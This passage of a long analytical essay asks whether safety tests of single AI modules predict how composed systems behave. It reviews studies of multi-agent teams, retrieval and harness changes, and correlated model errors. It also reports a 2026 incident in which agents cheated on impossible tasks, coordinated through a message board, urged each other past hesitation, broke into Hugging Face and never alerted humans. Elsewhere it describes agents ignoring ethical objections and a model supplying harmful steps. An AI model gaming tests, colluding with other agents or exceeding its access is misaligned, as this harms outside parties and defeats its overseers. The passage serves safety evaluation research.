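The other two tasks were software projects, in which a project manager divided the work among coding agents that approved one another's code. One program had to pick the 50 news articles that would attract the most views, from a collection in which false stories were more popular. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

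Language models from several companies graded each consultancy proposal from 1 to 7, once for business value and once for adherence to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published specification of how its models should behave. Shen and colleagues call the second grade the ethics score, though they stress that it does not measure ethics in general. For the software, they counted views, costs, false articles and missed cases of sepsis.

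With Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, the teams did better on business and worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, the single model's ethics score was 2.92 points higher than the team's, on a scale spanning 6 points. This was partly because the single model refused more often, and a refusal received almost full marks for ethics. When the researchers excluded refusals, 2.27 points of the gap remained, or about 78 percent. So the single model also wrote less harmful proposals when it did what the client asked. On a project to increase sales of a painkiller, for example, it averaged 5.16 and the team 3.42.

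A language model used as a grader might reward cautious wording. To check this, the researchers paid members of the public to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. The raters had to judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, regardless of its tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the single model an average of 0.72 and the teams 0.38, while the automatic graders gave 0.85 and 0.42. People therefore also rated the single model higher, though by a somewhat smaller margin. Only one person rated each proposal, so it is unknown how closely two raters would have agreed.

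### Narrow subtasks and ignored objections

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found two patterns that could explain the gap. The first is that dividing a task narrows what each agent considers. An agent with a broad role in the bank project might object to targeting poor borrowers, but an agent assigned to forecast fee income just forecast it. Managers tended to leave the ethical limits out of the subtasks they assigned.

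One of the news programs shows how badly this can go wrong. An agent wrote documentation which stated that the program would minimise the spread of misinformation. Another agent wrote the ranking code, which calculated

priority = 0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

and put the articles with the highest priority first. As a result, 88 percent of the recommended articles were false. The single model's program in the matching run subtracted a penalty for misinformation, and 20 percent of its articles were false. This looks more like a sign error between colleagues than a moral lapse. The researchers accept that some failures of alignment come from failures of competence, and for a customer who reads the articles it makes no difference.

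The second pattern is that objections did not change the final result. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but others ignored the concerns and then stopped writing to the agents who had raised them. In the software teams, reviewers were too deferential. One agent designed an evaluation script that favoured misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second had written a more balanced algorithm, but it approved the script without mentioning the conflict. Agents also softened bad ideas where a single model would have refused. The team's proposal for the bank still targeted poor districts, and added a plan for documenting the business reasons in case a regulator asked.

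The online shop's reviewing agent could fail in the same way. Its certificate doesn't show whether it still flags errors when another agent asks for approval, or whether the language model changes anything after a flag.

Transcripts are weaker evidence of cause than an experiment that removes one pattern at a time. But the gap depended little on how the teams were structured. The researchers sampled 90 consultancy teams of 3 to 16 agents, some with a strict hierarchy and some with none.

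Related failures also make teams less competent. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises a well-known taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues (2025), which groups the failures of language-model teams into faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and gaps in checking the work. The 2026 paper adds its own cases of agents that estimated probabilities together. In one, the agents criticised each other's views until a correct minority gave way. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

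An evaluator can partly test for gaps in checking by giving a single agent flawed work to review. Misalignment between agents is harder to detect by testing one agent, and faults in the design of a system are impossible to detect by testing an agent that isn't yet part of it.

### Other models, other gaps

Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison with Opus 4.5, a later model whose developer had specifically evaluated its safety as an agent. The table uses their regression results, with all ethics scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The last two columns, calculated from those results, show how much the newer model improved on the older one.

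| Setting | Team's shortfall, Opus 4.1 | Team's shortfall, Opus 4.5 | Improvement of the single model | Improvement of the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 | 0.066 | 0.504 |
| News articles | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.213 | 0.213 |
| Sepsis | 0.154 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.171 |

The gap between the single model and the team nearly closed in two of the three settings, which is strong evidence that teams are not inevitably worse than their members. In the third, the news task, both improved equally, so the gap stayed the same. The averages also hide a few Opus 4.5 teams that still wrote proposals with very low ethics scores in two consultancy tasks, one about a car plant and one about an election.

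Among the other models, Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team. GPT-5-mini did better business work alone than in a team, because agents in its teams often failed to format their emails correctly. OpenAI did not train its models on Claude's constitution, so the researchers also graded them against OpenAI's own specification. They again found differences in only some tasks, including 1.4 points on the bank's project and 0.3 on the valuation of an acquisition.

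Shen and colleagues therefore claim only that realistic tasks exist in which a model follows its specification when working alone but not in a team, and their results fully support this. They chose tasks that create a conflict between profit and ethics, so the size of the gap between the two settings does not indicate how ordinary teams behave.

The last two columns of the table bear on whether testing a model alone predicts how a team of them will behave. In the consultancy tasks, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 were nearly equal on ethics when tested alone, so an evaluator would have had no reason to expect their teams to differ by half the scale. In the news task, the same kind of test would have predicted the teams' improvement exactly. One explanation is that both models scored close to the top of the scale in the consultancy and sepsis tests. A test that nearly every candidate passes can't separate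 the robust ones from the fragile ones, but a harder single-model test might have.

### Safe models given safe documents

Adding a retriever can also make a model less safe, though it is a smaller change than adding other models. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models. Each model answered every question twice, once from its own knowledge and once with the five most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether the answers were safe.

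Only 5.3 percent of the sets of paragraphs contained a harmful answer. The table excludes those sets and gives the share of unsafe answers for seven of the models.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% |
| Mistral 7B (version 0.3) | 20.5% | 35.0% |
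| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% |

Llama 3 8B gave almost no unsafe answers on its own. When it was given documents, more than 80 percent of its unsafe answers came from sets of documents that the judges considered safe. Sometimes the model put harmless information to harmful use, such as when it turned a passage about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on escaping a pursuit. At other times it added dangerous knowledge of its own, despite an instruction to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training has less effect here because summarising sources is so unlike the situations it covers.

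Gemma seems to be an exception, but its low rate partly reflects incompetence. It was poor at using documents and also refused 22 percent of harmless questions.

The experiment changed the instructions and the documents at the same time, and a retriever chose the documents. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the documents themselves to separate the possible causes. They asked five small open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and documents on unrelated topics such as gardens. They counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of three automatic judges did.

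Every model gave the most unsafe answers when the documents included the answer. With documents that were only on the same topic, three models gave unsafe answers at about their usual rate or below it, Phi-4 did so slightly more often, and Qwen 2.5 clearly more often. Without documents, Qwen refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent. With documents on the topic, it noted that they lacked the answer and then supplied steps from its own knowledge. Unrelated documents made all five models safer, so a longer input is not enough to cause the problem. An and colleagues' finding that safe documents can make a safe model unsafe therefore holds for only some models.

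Some of that extra safety is misleading. When Phi-4 was asked about a method for causing fatal car accidents and had no documents, it refused because the request was harmful. When it had documents about gardening, it refused because they didn't mention the subject. Both replies pass a safety test, but the second doesn't show what the model would do if the retriever found a relevant document.

### How well the tests without documents predicted the rest

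The results of An and colleagues for eleven models give a rough estimate of how well module tests predict composed behaviour. The order of the models from safest to least safe was mostly the same with and without documents. In a straight-line fit to the published rates for all eleven, the rate without documents explains about 83 percent of the variation in the rate with safe documents. This is a respectable prediction and counts against the claim that module tests are useless.

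But most of that success comes from three very unsafe models. Among the eight models that gave unsafe answers less than 5 percent of the time on their own, the same calculation explains only about 20 percent of the variation. Some drop is inevitable, because these eight differ less to begin with, and eight is a small number. Still, the models in the first three rows of the table all gave unsafe answers 0.3 percent of the time on their own, and with safe documents one of them did so more than ten times as often as another.

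Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a similar pattern in five models. Phi-4 was the safest both with and without documents. Qwen was the third safest without documents but the least safe when it had documents that contained the answer or covered its topic.

So testing the model alone works well for rejecting bad models but poorly for choosing among good ones, which is what an evaluator who certifies only good models needs to do. An easy improvement for the shop would be to test the language model with recorded passages from the retriever. This would still test a single module, but in conditions closer to actual use.

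### A preference that appears only in conversation

Groups of agents can develop a bias that their members did not seem to have. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a naming game played by 24 copies of a model. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list, gaining points if their choices matched and losing points otherwise. Each agent remembered only its own last five games and didn't know that it belonged to a group. The experiment covered four models, three from the Llama family and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

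Every group eventually agreed on one letter. Some letters won much more often than others, although each should have won equally often if the agents had no preferences. To test whether the models favored those letters from the start, the researchers examined the agents' first choices, made when they had no memories. Two of the four models showed no detectable preference when choosing from ten letters, and none showed one when choosing from two. A preference still appeared by an agent's third game.

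The cause was how agents responded to their memories. In one case with the letters M and Q, an agent had failed to match twice, with the players' choices swapped between the two games. It then chose M 85 percent of the time. With every M and Q in that history swapped, an agent without a preference would choose Q 85 percent of the time, but the model chose it only 45 percent of the time. Differences like this made M succeed more often, and each success gave other agents a reason to choose it.

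The single agent therefore showed the bias in its response to a particular history, but not when tested with an empty memory. An evaluator could have found the bias without assembling a group, by giving one agent many histories and their mirror images, although the evaluator would have to know which histories a group tends to produce. The study is thus strong evidence that a group can show a bias that a simple module test misses, but weaker evidence that no module test could have caught it.

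### When a model recognises the test

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the agents may have learned about the game in training and only repeated a known result. Language models learn from published text, which includes many papers on such games. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled. Most models identified it as a coordination game and gave the strategy of repeating a successful choice. Fewer predicted that everyone would end up with the same choice.

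In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that every model they asked described the game as one against a single partner. If agents had followed the advice to keep their first successful letter, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. The reply is most convincing on bias, because knowledge of coordination games might help a group agree on some letter but gives no reason to prefer M to Q.

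The exchange concerns a harmless game, but the same thing could happen in any safety test, and die testing has no equivalent. A tester switches a chip into test mode, and engineers know exactly what that changes. A language model may detect a test from the text alone, through clues such as an implausible customer name or a question that resembles a published benchmark. If it then behaves more carefully than it would in use, its certificate describes behaviour that customers will not see. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the model can detect it every time.

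A model may recognize that it is being tested without behaving differently. To find out whether its behavior changes, an evaluator has to give it the same task with and without the clues that it is a test and compare the results.

It could also distort comparisons between a model and a team. The bank's full request might look like an ethics test to a single model, whereas an email asking for a projection of fee income looks like ordinary work. This could explain part of the gap that Shen and colleagues measured. The shop's best safeguard is to test with real conversations, with customers' personal details replaced, and to compare the results with the system's behavior after release.

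### Changes that were each safe alone

The studies of teams and documents compare how a model behaves alone and in combination. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a system is safe when it includes two changes that an evaluator approved separately, which is closer to the question certification has to answer.

One paper studies agents that rewrite their own harness, which is the software around the model, including its memory, instructions, stored procedures and tools. In a simple example from the paper, one change adds Bob to the group of people with access to bank accounts, and another stores a bank account in the agent's memory. Bob can't reach the account after either change alone, but he can after both.

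For each pair of changes, the researchers ran the same request with neither change, with each one alone and with both. They kept a pair only if the first three runs were safe and each change left the agent able to do its job. They counted how often the run with both changes was unsafe. They also tested sets of three changes, which they kept only if every smaller combination had passed. All the runs used one model, Qwen3-32B, and none involved an attacker.

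| Benchmark | Unsafe pairs, among those safe separately | Unsafe triples, among those safe in every smaller combination |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | Too few to analyse |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

The 18 unsafe triples are examples of the three-way faults that pairwise testing can miss.

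As Zhang and colleagues say, these percentages are not estimates of how often real systems fail. The AgentDojo runs all used the same new tool and variants of one banking request, to calculate a refund, so the 22 failures are more like repeats of one problem than separate problems. For Agent Security Bench, the researchers deliberately added tools that could do damage, such as one that shuts a system down.

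When a model's behaviour varies, a failure can also be due to chance. Suppose an agent breaks a rule 10 percent of the time, regardless of which changes are made. If an evaluator runs each configuration once, 10 percent of the pairs that pass the first three runs will fail the fourth by chance. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by checking the tool calls and their effects for signs that the violation needed both changes. Running every configuration several times would be a stronger safeguard.

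They also built a monitor that tries to anticipate the dangerous combinations. When the harness changes, a program looks for existing parts that might interact with the change, and a small language model discards the implausible matches. While the agent works, the monitor calls a safety checker only when every part of a listed combination is active. The monitor cut failures from 22 to 2 on AgentDojo and from 19 to 1 on Agent Security Bench while checking at most about a third of the agent's actions. Checking every action left 1 failure on AgentDojo and none on Agent Security Bench. Descriptions of the parts were therefore enough to flag most of the failures, even though the separate safety tests had not revealed them.

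### An experiment to measure prediction

The harness study nearly measures whether separate tests predict the behaviour of the whole. It shows how often combinations fail when every part passed, but the researchers set aside the combinations in which some part did not pass. Without the failure rate for those combinations, we can't tell whether the passes were informative.

Suppose evaluators build 200 systems. In 150 of them every module passed its test, and 15 of these systems (10 percent) prove unsafe. In the other 50, at least one module failed. If 25 of those 50 are unsafe (50 percent), the module tests were very informative about system safety. If only 5 are unsafe, the rate is again 10 percent and the tests were uninformative. Both cases include the same 15 unsafe systems whose modules all passed, so examples of this kind, however many are collected, cannot show whether module tests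 predict system safety.

A full experiment would treat the matter as forecasting. Researchers would choose the modules, the tests and the arrangements in advance, and include some weak modules as well as good ones. They would test each module alone, build the systems and measure how often each system does harm. With 1,000 tasks per system, a true rate of 5 percent would usually come out between about 3.6 and 6.4 percent. They would use two thirds of the systems to work out a rule for turning module results into forecasts. Then they would apply the rule to the remaining third and calculate

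share of variation explained = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A score near 1 would mean that module tests predict the behaviour of new systems well, while a score of 0 or less would mean that they do no better than guessing the average every time. The researchers should report a separate score for systems in which every module passed, because the results with documents suggest that module tests predict the behaviour of those systems least well.

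Three kinds of forecast would be worth comparing. The first would use only tests of each module by itself. The second would add tests in realistic surroundings, such as a model given recorded passages or an agent given a remembered history. The third would add a description of how the modules connect. The third might do well, since *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that it is feasible to predict a team's most likely kind of failure from its configuration alone. If the second forecast did much better than the first, evaluators could keep certifying modules but use more realistic tests. If only the third did well, a module's certificate would be of little use without a description of how the modules connect.

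The experiment should use current models, since all the studies described here used models from 2025 or earlier. Between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in one task but did not change in another. A forecasting rule that worked for one generation of models would therefore need testing again on the next, with new systems that were not used to produce the rule.

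## Whether parts fail independently

Knowing exactly how often each module fails in use is not enough to work out how often the system fails, because that also depends on whether the modules fail on the same occasions. Multiplying the yields of individual dies to get the yield of a chip package assumes that a die is equally likely to be bad whether or not the die beside it is bad, which chipmakers have long known to be false.

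### Defects that come in clusters

A scratch spoils neighbouring dies, and a machine that drifts out of adjustment spoils whole wafers. If defects landed at random, with an average of λ per die, the share of dies with no defect would be e^(−λ). Chipmakers often use the negative binomial model instead:

Y = (1 + λ/α)^(−α)

A small α means strong clustering, and a very large α gives the random formula. With an average of one defect per die, random scatter gives a yield of 37 percent. The yield rises to 44 percent if α is 2 and 58 percent if α is 0.5, because the same number of defects lands on fewer dies.

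Clustering of defects can also raise package yield. Suppose half of a manufacturer's wafers yield 99 percent and half yield 81 percent, for an average of 90. If workers mix dies from all the wafers, a ten-die package has a 35 percent chance of being good. If they take all ten dies for each package from one wafer, the average chance is (0.99¹⁰ + 0.81¹⁰)/2, or 51 percent.

Clustering does harm when there are spare parts. In the earlier example of a 1,000-wire link between chiplets, the wires broke independently. A link with the same average number of broken wires would do worse if each defect broke two neighbouring wires.

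| Share of links that fail | Wires break independently | Wires break in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No spare wire | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| One spare wire | 0.5% | 4.9% |

Clustering halves the failures when there is no spare, but makes them about ten times as common when there is one spare, because a single spare can't replace two wires.

### A chain and a checker

A chain of AI modules fails less often when its modules fail on the same tasks than when they fail independently. Suppose a chain needs all ten of its modules, and each fails on 1 percent of tasks. If the failures are independent, the chain's failure rate is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent. If all ten modules fail on the same tasks, the rate is only 1 percent.

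Suppose a worker gets 1 percent of tasks wrong and a checker reviews every result. If the checker misses 1 percent of the worker's errors, 0.01 percent of tasks go wrong undetected. If it misses 30 percent, the figure is 0.3 percent. Over the shop's 100,000 refund conversations a year, that is 300 undetected errors instead of 10.

An evaluator who assumes independence will therefore overstate the risk in the chain and understate it in the checked system. The second mistake is worse, because developers add checkers where errors matter most. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation for two models with error rates p₁ and p₂:

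chance that both err = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are independent. With both rates at 1 percent, the first term is 0.01 percent and the second is 0.99 percent times ρ. A correlation of 0.29 is then enough to raise the total to 0.3 percent. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between the answers of pairs of models that judged whether claims were true, so a checker that misses 30 percent of the worker's failures is not a far-fetched assumption. (Their models erred much more often than 1 percent, and rarer errors might be more or less correlated.)

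### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers once hoped to get very reliable programs by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked separately from the same specification.

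Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and none of the others failed on more than 1 percent of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if they failed independently, and eight versions failed on two of those inputs. Some students had made equivalent mistakes, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

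A model that Eckhardt and Lee had published in 1985 explains how isolated programmers can produce correlated failures. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on a given input. Two versions written separately both fail on that input with probability θ², so over all inputs

chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that one task in 30 is hard, and that a worker and a checker each fail on 30 percent of the hard tasks and never on the others. Each then fails on 1 percent of all tasks, but they fail together on 0.3 percent. This is the same figure as in the worker-and-checker example, even though here the two share no code or data and don't communicate.

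The experiment shows that keeping developers apart doesn't justify multiplying their programs' failure rates. A second version can still be useful, since 0.3 percent is much better than 1 percent. The experiment used one small program and student programmers, so the factor of ten may not apply elsewhere.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies have more in common than those students did, because their makers train them on much of the same public text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match 33 percent of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options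 per question, wrong answers matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even those with different makers and designs, which suggests that the problem may grow as models improve.

Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong option can mislead anyone. The 60 percent also leaves out questions that only one model got wrong, so it is not the chance that a checker misses an error. But the agreement does affect certificates, because evaluators often use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as the answer key overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own maker.

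Adding more checkers helps less than their number suggests. In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For k judges with an average error correlation φ, the number of independent votes that they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli measured a correlation (φ) of 0.391 between the judges' errors, which makes nine judges worth 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 1/φ, or 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and people often disagree about these sentences, so some of the 51 may be defensible readings that the models share. Other tasks give similar results,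 though. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found five models to be worth about 1.6 independent evaluations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Measuring models in pairs isn't enough to find out how often a whole group fails together. For example, three models might each fail half the time, with the first two independent and the third failing exactly when only one of them fails. Every pair looks independent, but all three never fail together. If the third instead fails exactly when the first two both fail or both succeed, every pair still looks independent, but all three fail together 25 percent of the time.

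Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3 percent. No method of choosing among the models' answers could therefore get more than 94.8 percent right. With only 17 cases, the true rate of joint failure could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent, and any mistake in the answer key would add to the count.

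Even when one model has the right answer, a majority vote may still be wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions. A majority vote scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, because the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

### How connections spread or stop errors

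Connected modules can also fail together because one passes its error to the next. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using the same tools, instructions and computing budget throughout. Teams whose agents worked separately, with no check on their results, amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a central coordinator that checked the work.

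These factors count errors in the records of the agents' work, not failed tasks. If a single agent fails a task more than 6 percent of the time, a team can't fail it 17 times as often. Measured by results, the teams ranged from 81 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis to 70 percent worse on planning tasks whose steps had to be done in order. The researchers' formula for predicting performance explained only 37 percent of the variation, though it picked the best arrangement for 87 percent of the tasks held back for testing.

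A central agent doesn't always stop errors from spreading. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports that errors spread quickly in teams that are densely connected or communicate through a hub, and more slowly in decentralized ones. This is compatible with the earlier result if a hub that checks messages stops errors and one that only forwards them sends each error to everyone.

The paper models errors much as epidemiologists model infections. In a simple version, each agent has k contacts, an error passes along each contact with probability β per round, and an agent corrects its error with probability δ. While few agents have the error, their number changes each round by a factor of

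1 − δ + βk

With β at 5 percent and δ at 20 percent, the factor is 0.95 for three contacts, so the error dies out, and 1.05 for five, so it spreads. Cutting every connection would also stop useful corrections. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) cites experiments in which moderately sparse connections suppressed errors while letting useful information through.

The most encouraging result for modular certification is that measurements of single agents can predict how far errors spread. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, inserted errors into six kinds of team, measured how much of an incoming error each agent passed on, and combined these measurements along the team's connections. In the simplest case, if three agents in a row pass on 60, 50 and 90 percent of an error, 27 percent reaches the end. When test conditions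 were ranked by how far errors spread, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a statistical model fitted directly to the final results. The method also identified which agent most needed help, and giving that agent retrieved documents raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points.

However, Yu and colleagues measured the agents while the agents were working in the teams. A component certificate would require measurements from one team to predict the same agent's behaviour in another, and they did not test this. They also predicted how much the content of the answers changed, not how often the teams failed.

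### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. It intended each agent to work alone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents left messages for one another through a shared internal service, gained access to the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

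OpenAI invited two staff members of the evaluator METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the message board and about 700 that joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. More than 90 percent of 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it.

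The agents shared a false belief, and hundreds of them spent days acting on it. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they had found a way to produce the expected answers by cheating. But they believed that an automatic scorer would read the records of their work and reject those answers, and most joined the attack at least partly to learn about this scorer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have submitted the answers at once.

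The agents also gave one another permission to proceed. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not harm an outside company, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A test of the first agent alone might have ended at the pause and recorded a pass. Agents sometimes restrained one another too. One vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, and the agent that had proposed it complied. A few agents refused to take part. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

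It is still uncertain how much of this behaviour spread from agent to agent and how much each copy would have shown anyway. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The 90 percent figure therefore describes a self-selected group out of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. Simon (2026) notes in *The Crowd in the Machine* that agents invented some of the same conventions separately, which could reflect shared training or similar instructions.

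OpenAI's findings support both explanations. It reports that agents adopted goals from one another, but it also suspects that they learned to communicate this way from training in teams. OpenAI's technical report adds that the research model trained while agents were already using an earlier message board. The copies also faced similar situations. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board.

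Wijk and colleagues had six days to investigate about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

These numbers don't estimate how customers' agents would behave. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software in its products can make the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test.

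### Different models, separate evidence and fewer shared channels

Anderson recommends that monitors come from a different model family than the agents they watch. The evidence supports this, but the benefit may be modest. Gorbett and colleagues used models' internal activity to read whether each model classified a claim as true or false. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models classified as true fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method of reading the internal activity, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

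Using a checker from a different model family should help more when errors are rare. If two models each err 20 percent of the time, the formula for joint errors gives 9.8 percent at a correlation of 0.36 and 8.2 percent at 0.26. If each errs 1 percent of the time, it gives 0.37 and 0.27 percent. Choosing another family would then remove about a quarter of the undetected errors, but there would still be 27 times as many as if the models erred independently. Individual pairs in the study differed far more, accepting between 0.5 and 29 percent of false claims. A developer should therefore choose a checker mainly by testing it on the worker's actual errors, and only secondarily by its family.

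Mixing models in a chain can even make more tasks fail. Ten steps that use the same model may all fail on the same tasks, while ten different models can each fail on tasks that the others would have handled. A developer might reasonably use one good model for the successive steps and another for the check.

Few companies publish what they train on, so it is hard to tell how much separate training data would help. Giving the language model and the reviewing agent separate evidence is easier. If the shop's retriever returns the policy for the wrong product and both rely on that passage, both may approve the wrong refund, even if different companies made them. The reviewing agent could look up the policy by product number, and a short program could compare the refund amount with the price paid. Such a program has faults too, but they have little in common with a language model's.

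Limits on shared channels can stop errors from spreading, but they don't stop identical copies from making the same mistake separately. The limits are also hard to enforce. OpenAI rebuilt the service that its agents had misused in early July, which erased their messages, and within days the agents set up another board. The company now isolates test environments more strictly and monitors the agents' written reasoning. It estimates that such monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

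The shop can't remove every shared channel, because all copies of its language model need an up-to-date refund ledger to enforce the $200 limit. It can restrict the ledger to order numbers, amounts and dates, so that a customer who manipulates one copy can't use the ledger to pass instructions to the rest. The restriction also prevents one copy from passing the others a warning about a fraudster.

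### Measuring how far diversity helps

To measure how much diversity helps, researchers would need to count the worker's failures that a checker misses, because tests of agreement between models can't settle the question. They would also need to compare checkers of equal accuracy that differ in one respect at a time: the same model, another model from the same family, a model from another family, or the same model with separate evidence. Distinguishing a checker that misses 37 percent of failures from one that misses 27 percent takes roughly 340 failures. If the worker fails on 1 percent of tasks, collecting that many takes about 34,000 tasks with reliable answers. Chen's 17 joint failures show how scarce such cases are.

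Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial substitute for reliable answers when these are missing. They give each model a claim and its opposite, such as "the order is within the return period" and "the order is outside the return period". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. Counting these cases gives only a minimum number of shared errors, because models that accept the false claim and reject the true one don't contradict themselves.

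To measure the effect of training data, researchers could train small models from scratch on separate collections of text and compare their joint failures with those of models trained on the same text. According to The Decoder, METR has suggested that developers investigate incidents in a related way, by removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

Developers could test whether misbehavior spreads between agents or has a common cause by rerunning tasks like those in the July incident in a sealed simulation and randomly choosing which agents can read other agents' messages. If 80 percent of the isolated agents misbehaved and 90 percent of the connected ones did, most of the problem would lie in the model or the tasks. If the figures were 5 and 90 percent, communication between agents would be the main cause. Repeating the experiment with copies of one model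 and with a mix of models from different families would show whether diversity slows the spread.

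## What a part's certificate counts for in existing approval schemes

Many parts of aircraft, cars and electrical goods are certified before anyone has designed the product they will go into. The bodies that run these schemes have no general theory of how parts combine. Instead, they limit what a part's certificate can prove and require a separate decision on the finished product.

### Equipment approved for manufacture but not for installation

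A Technical Standard Order (TSO) is a minimum performance standard that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets for one type of article, such as a satellite-navigation receiver. A company whose article meets the standard receives an authorisation that approves the article's design and production. According to the FAA's *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)*, this authorisation is not an approval to install and use the article in an aircraft.

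Suppose a navigation receiver passes its accuracy, heat and vibration tests on the bench. An installer then mounts its antenna beside a satellite telephone's antenna, and the telephone's transmissions drown out the navigation signal. The receiver still meets its TSO, but the installation is unsafe. US rules for large aeroplanes therefore require applicants to evaluate an aircraft's systems separately and in relation to one another.

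The bench results still save work. Under the similar British scheme, an applicant can claim credit for the equipment's authorisation when showing that the aircraft meets its own requirements, according to the aviation training company Sassofia (2022). For instance, the applicant doesn't have to repeat the vibration test unless the receiver will shake harder on this aircraft than it did on the bench.

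### Accepting shared avionics in steps

DO-297, a 2005 guidance document from the US aviation standards body RTCA, deals with the shared aircraft computers that Rushby wrote about. It allows a company to collect evidence for such a system in steps, which it calls incremental acceptance:

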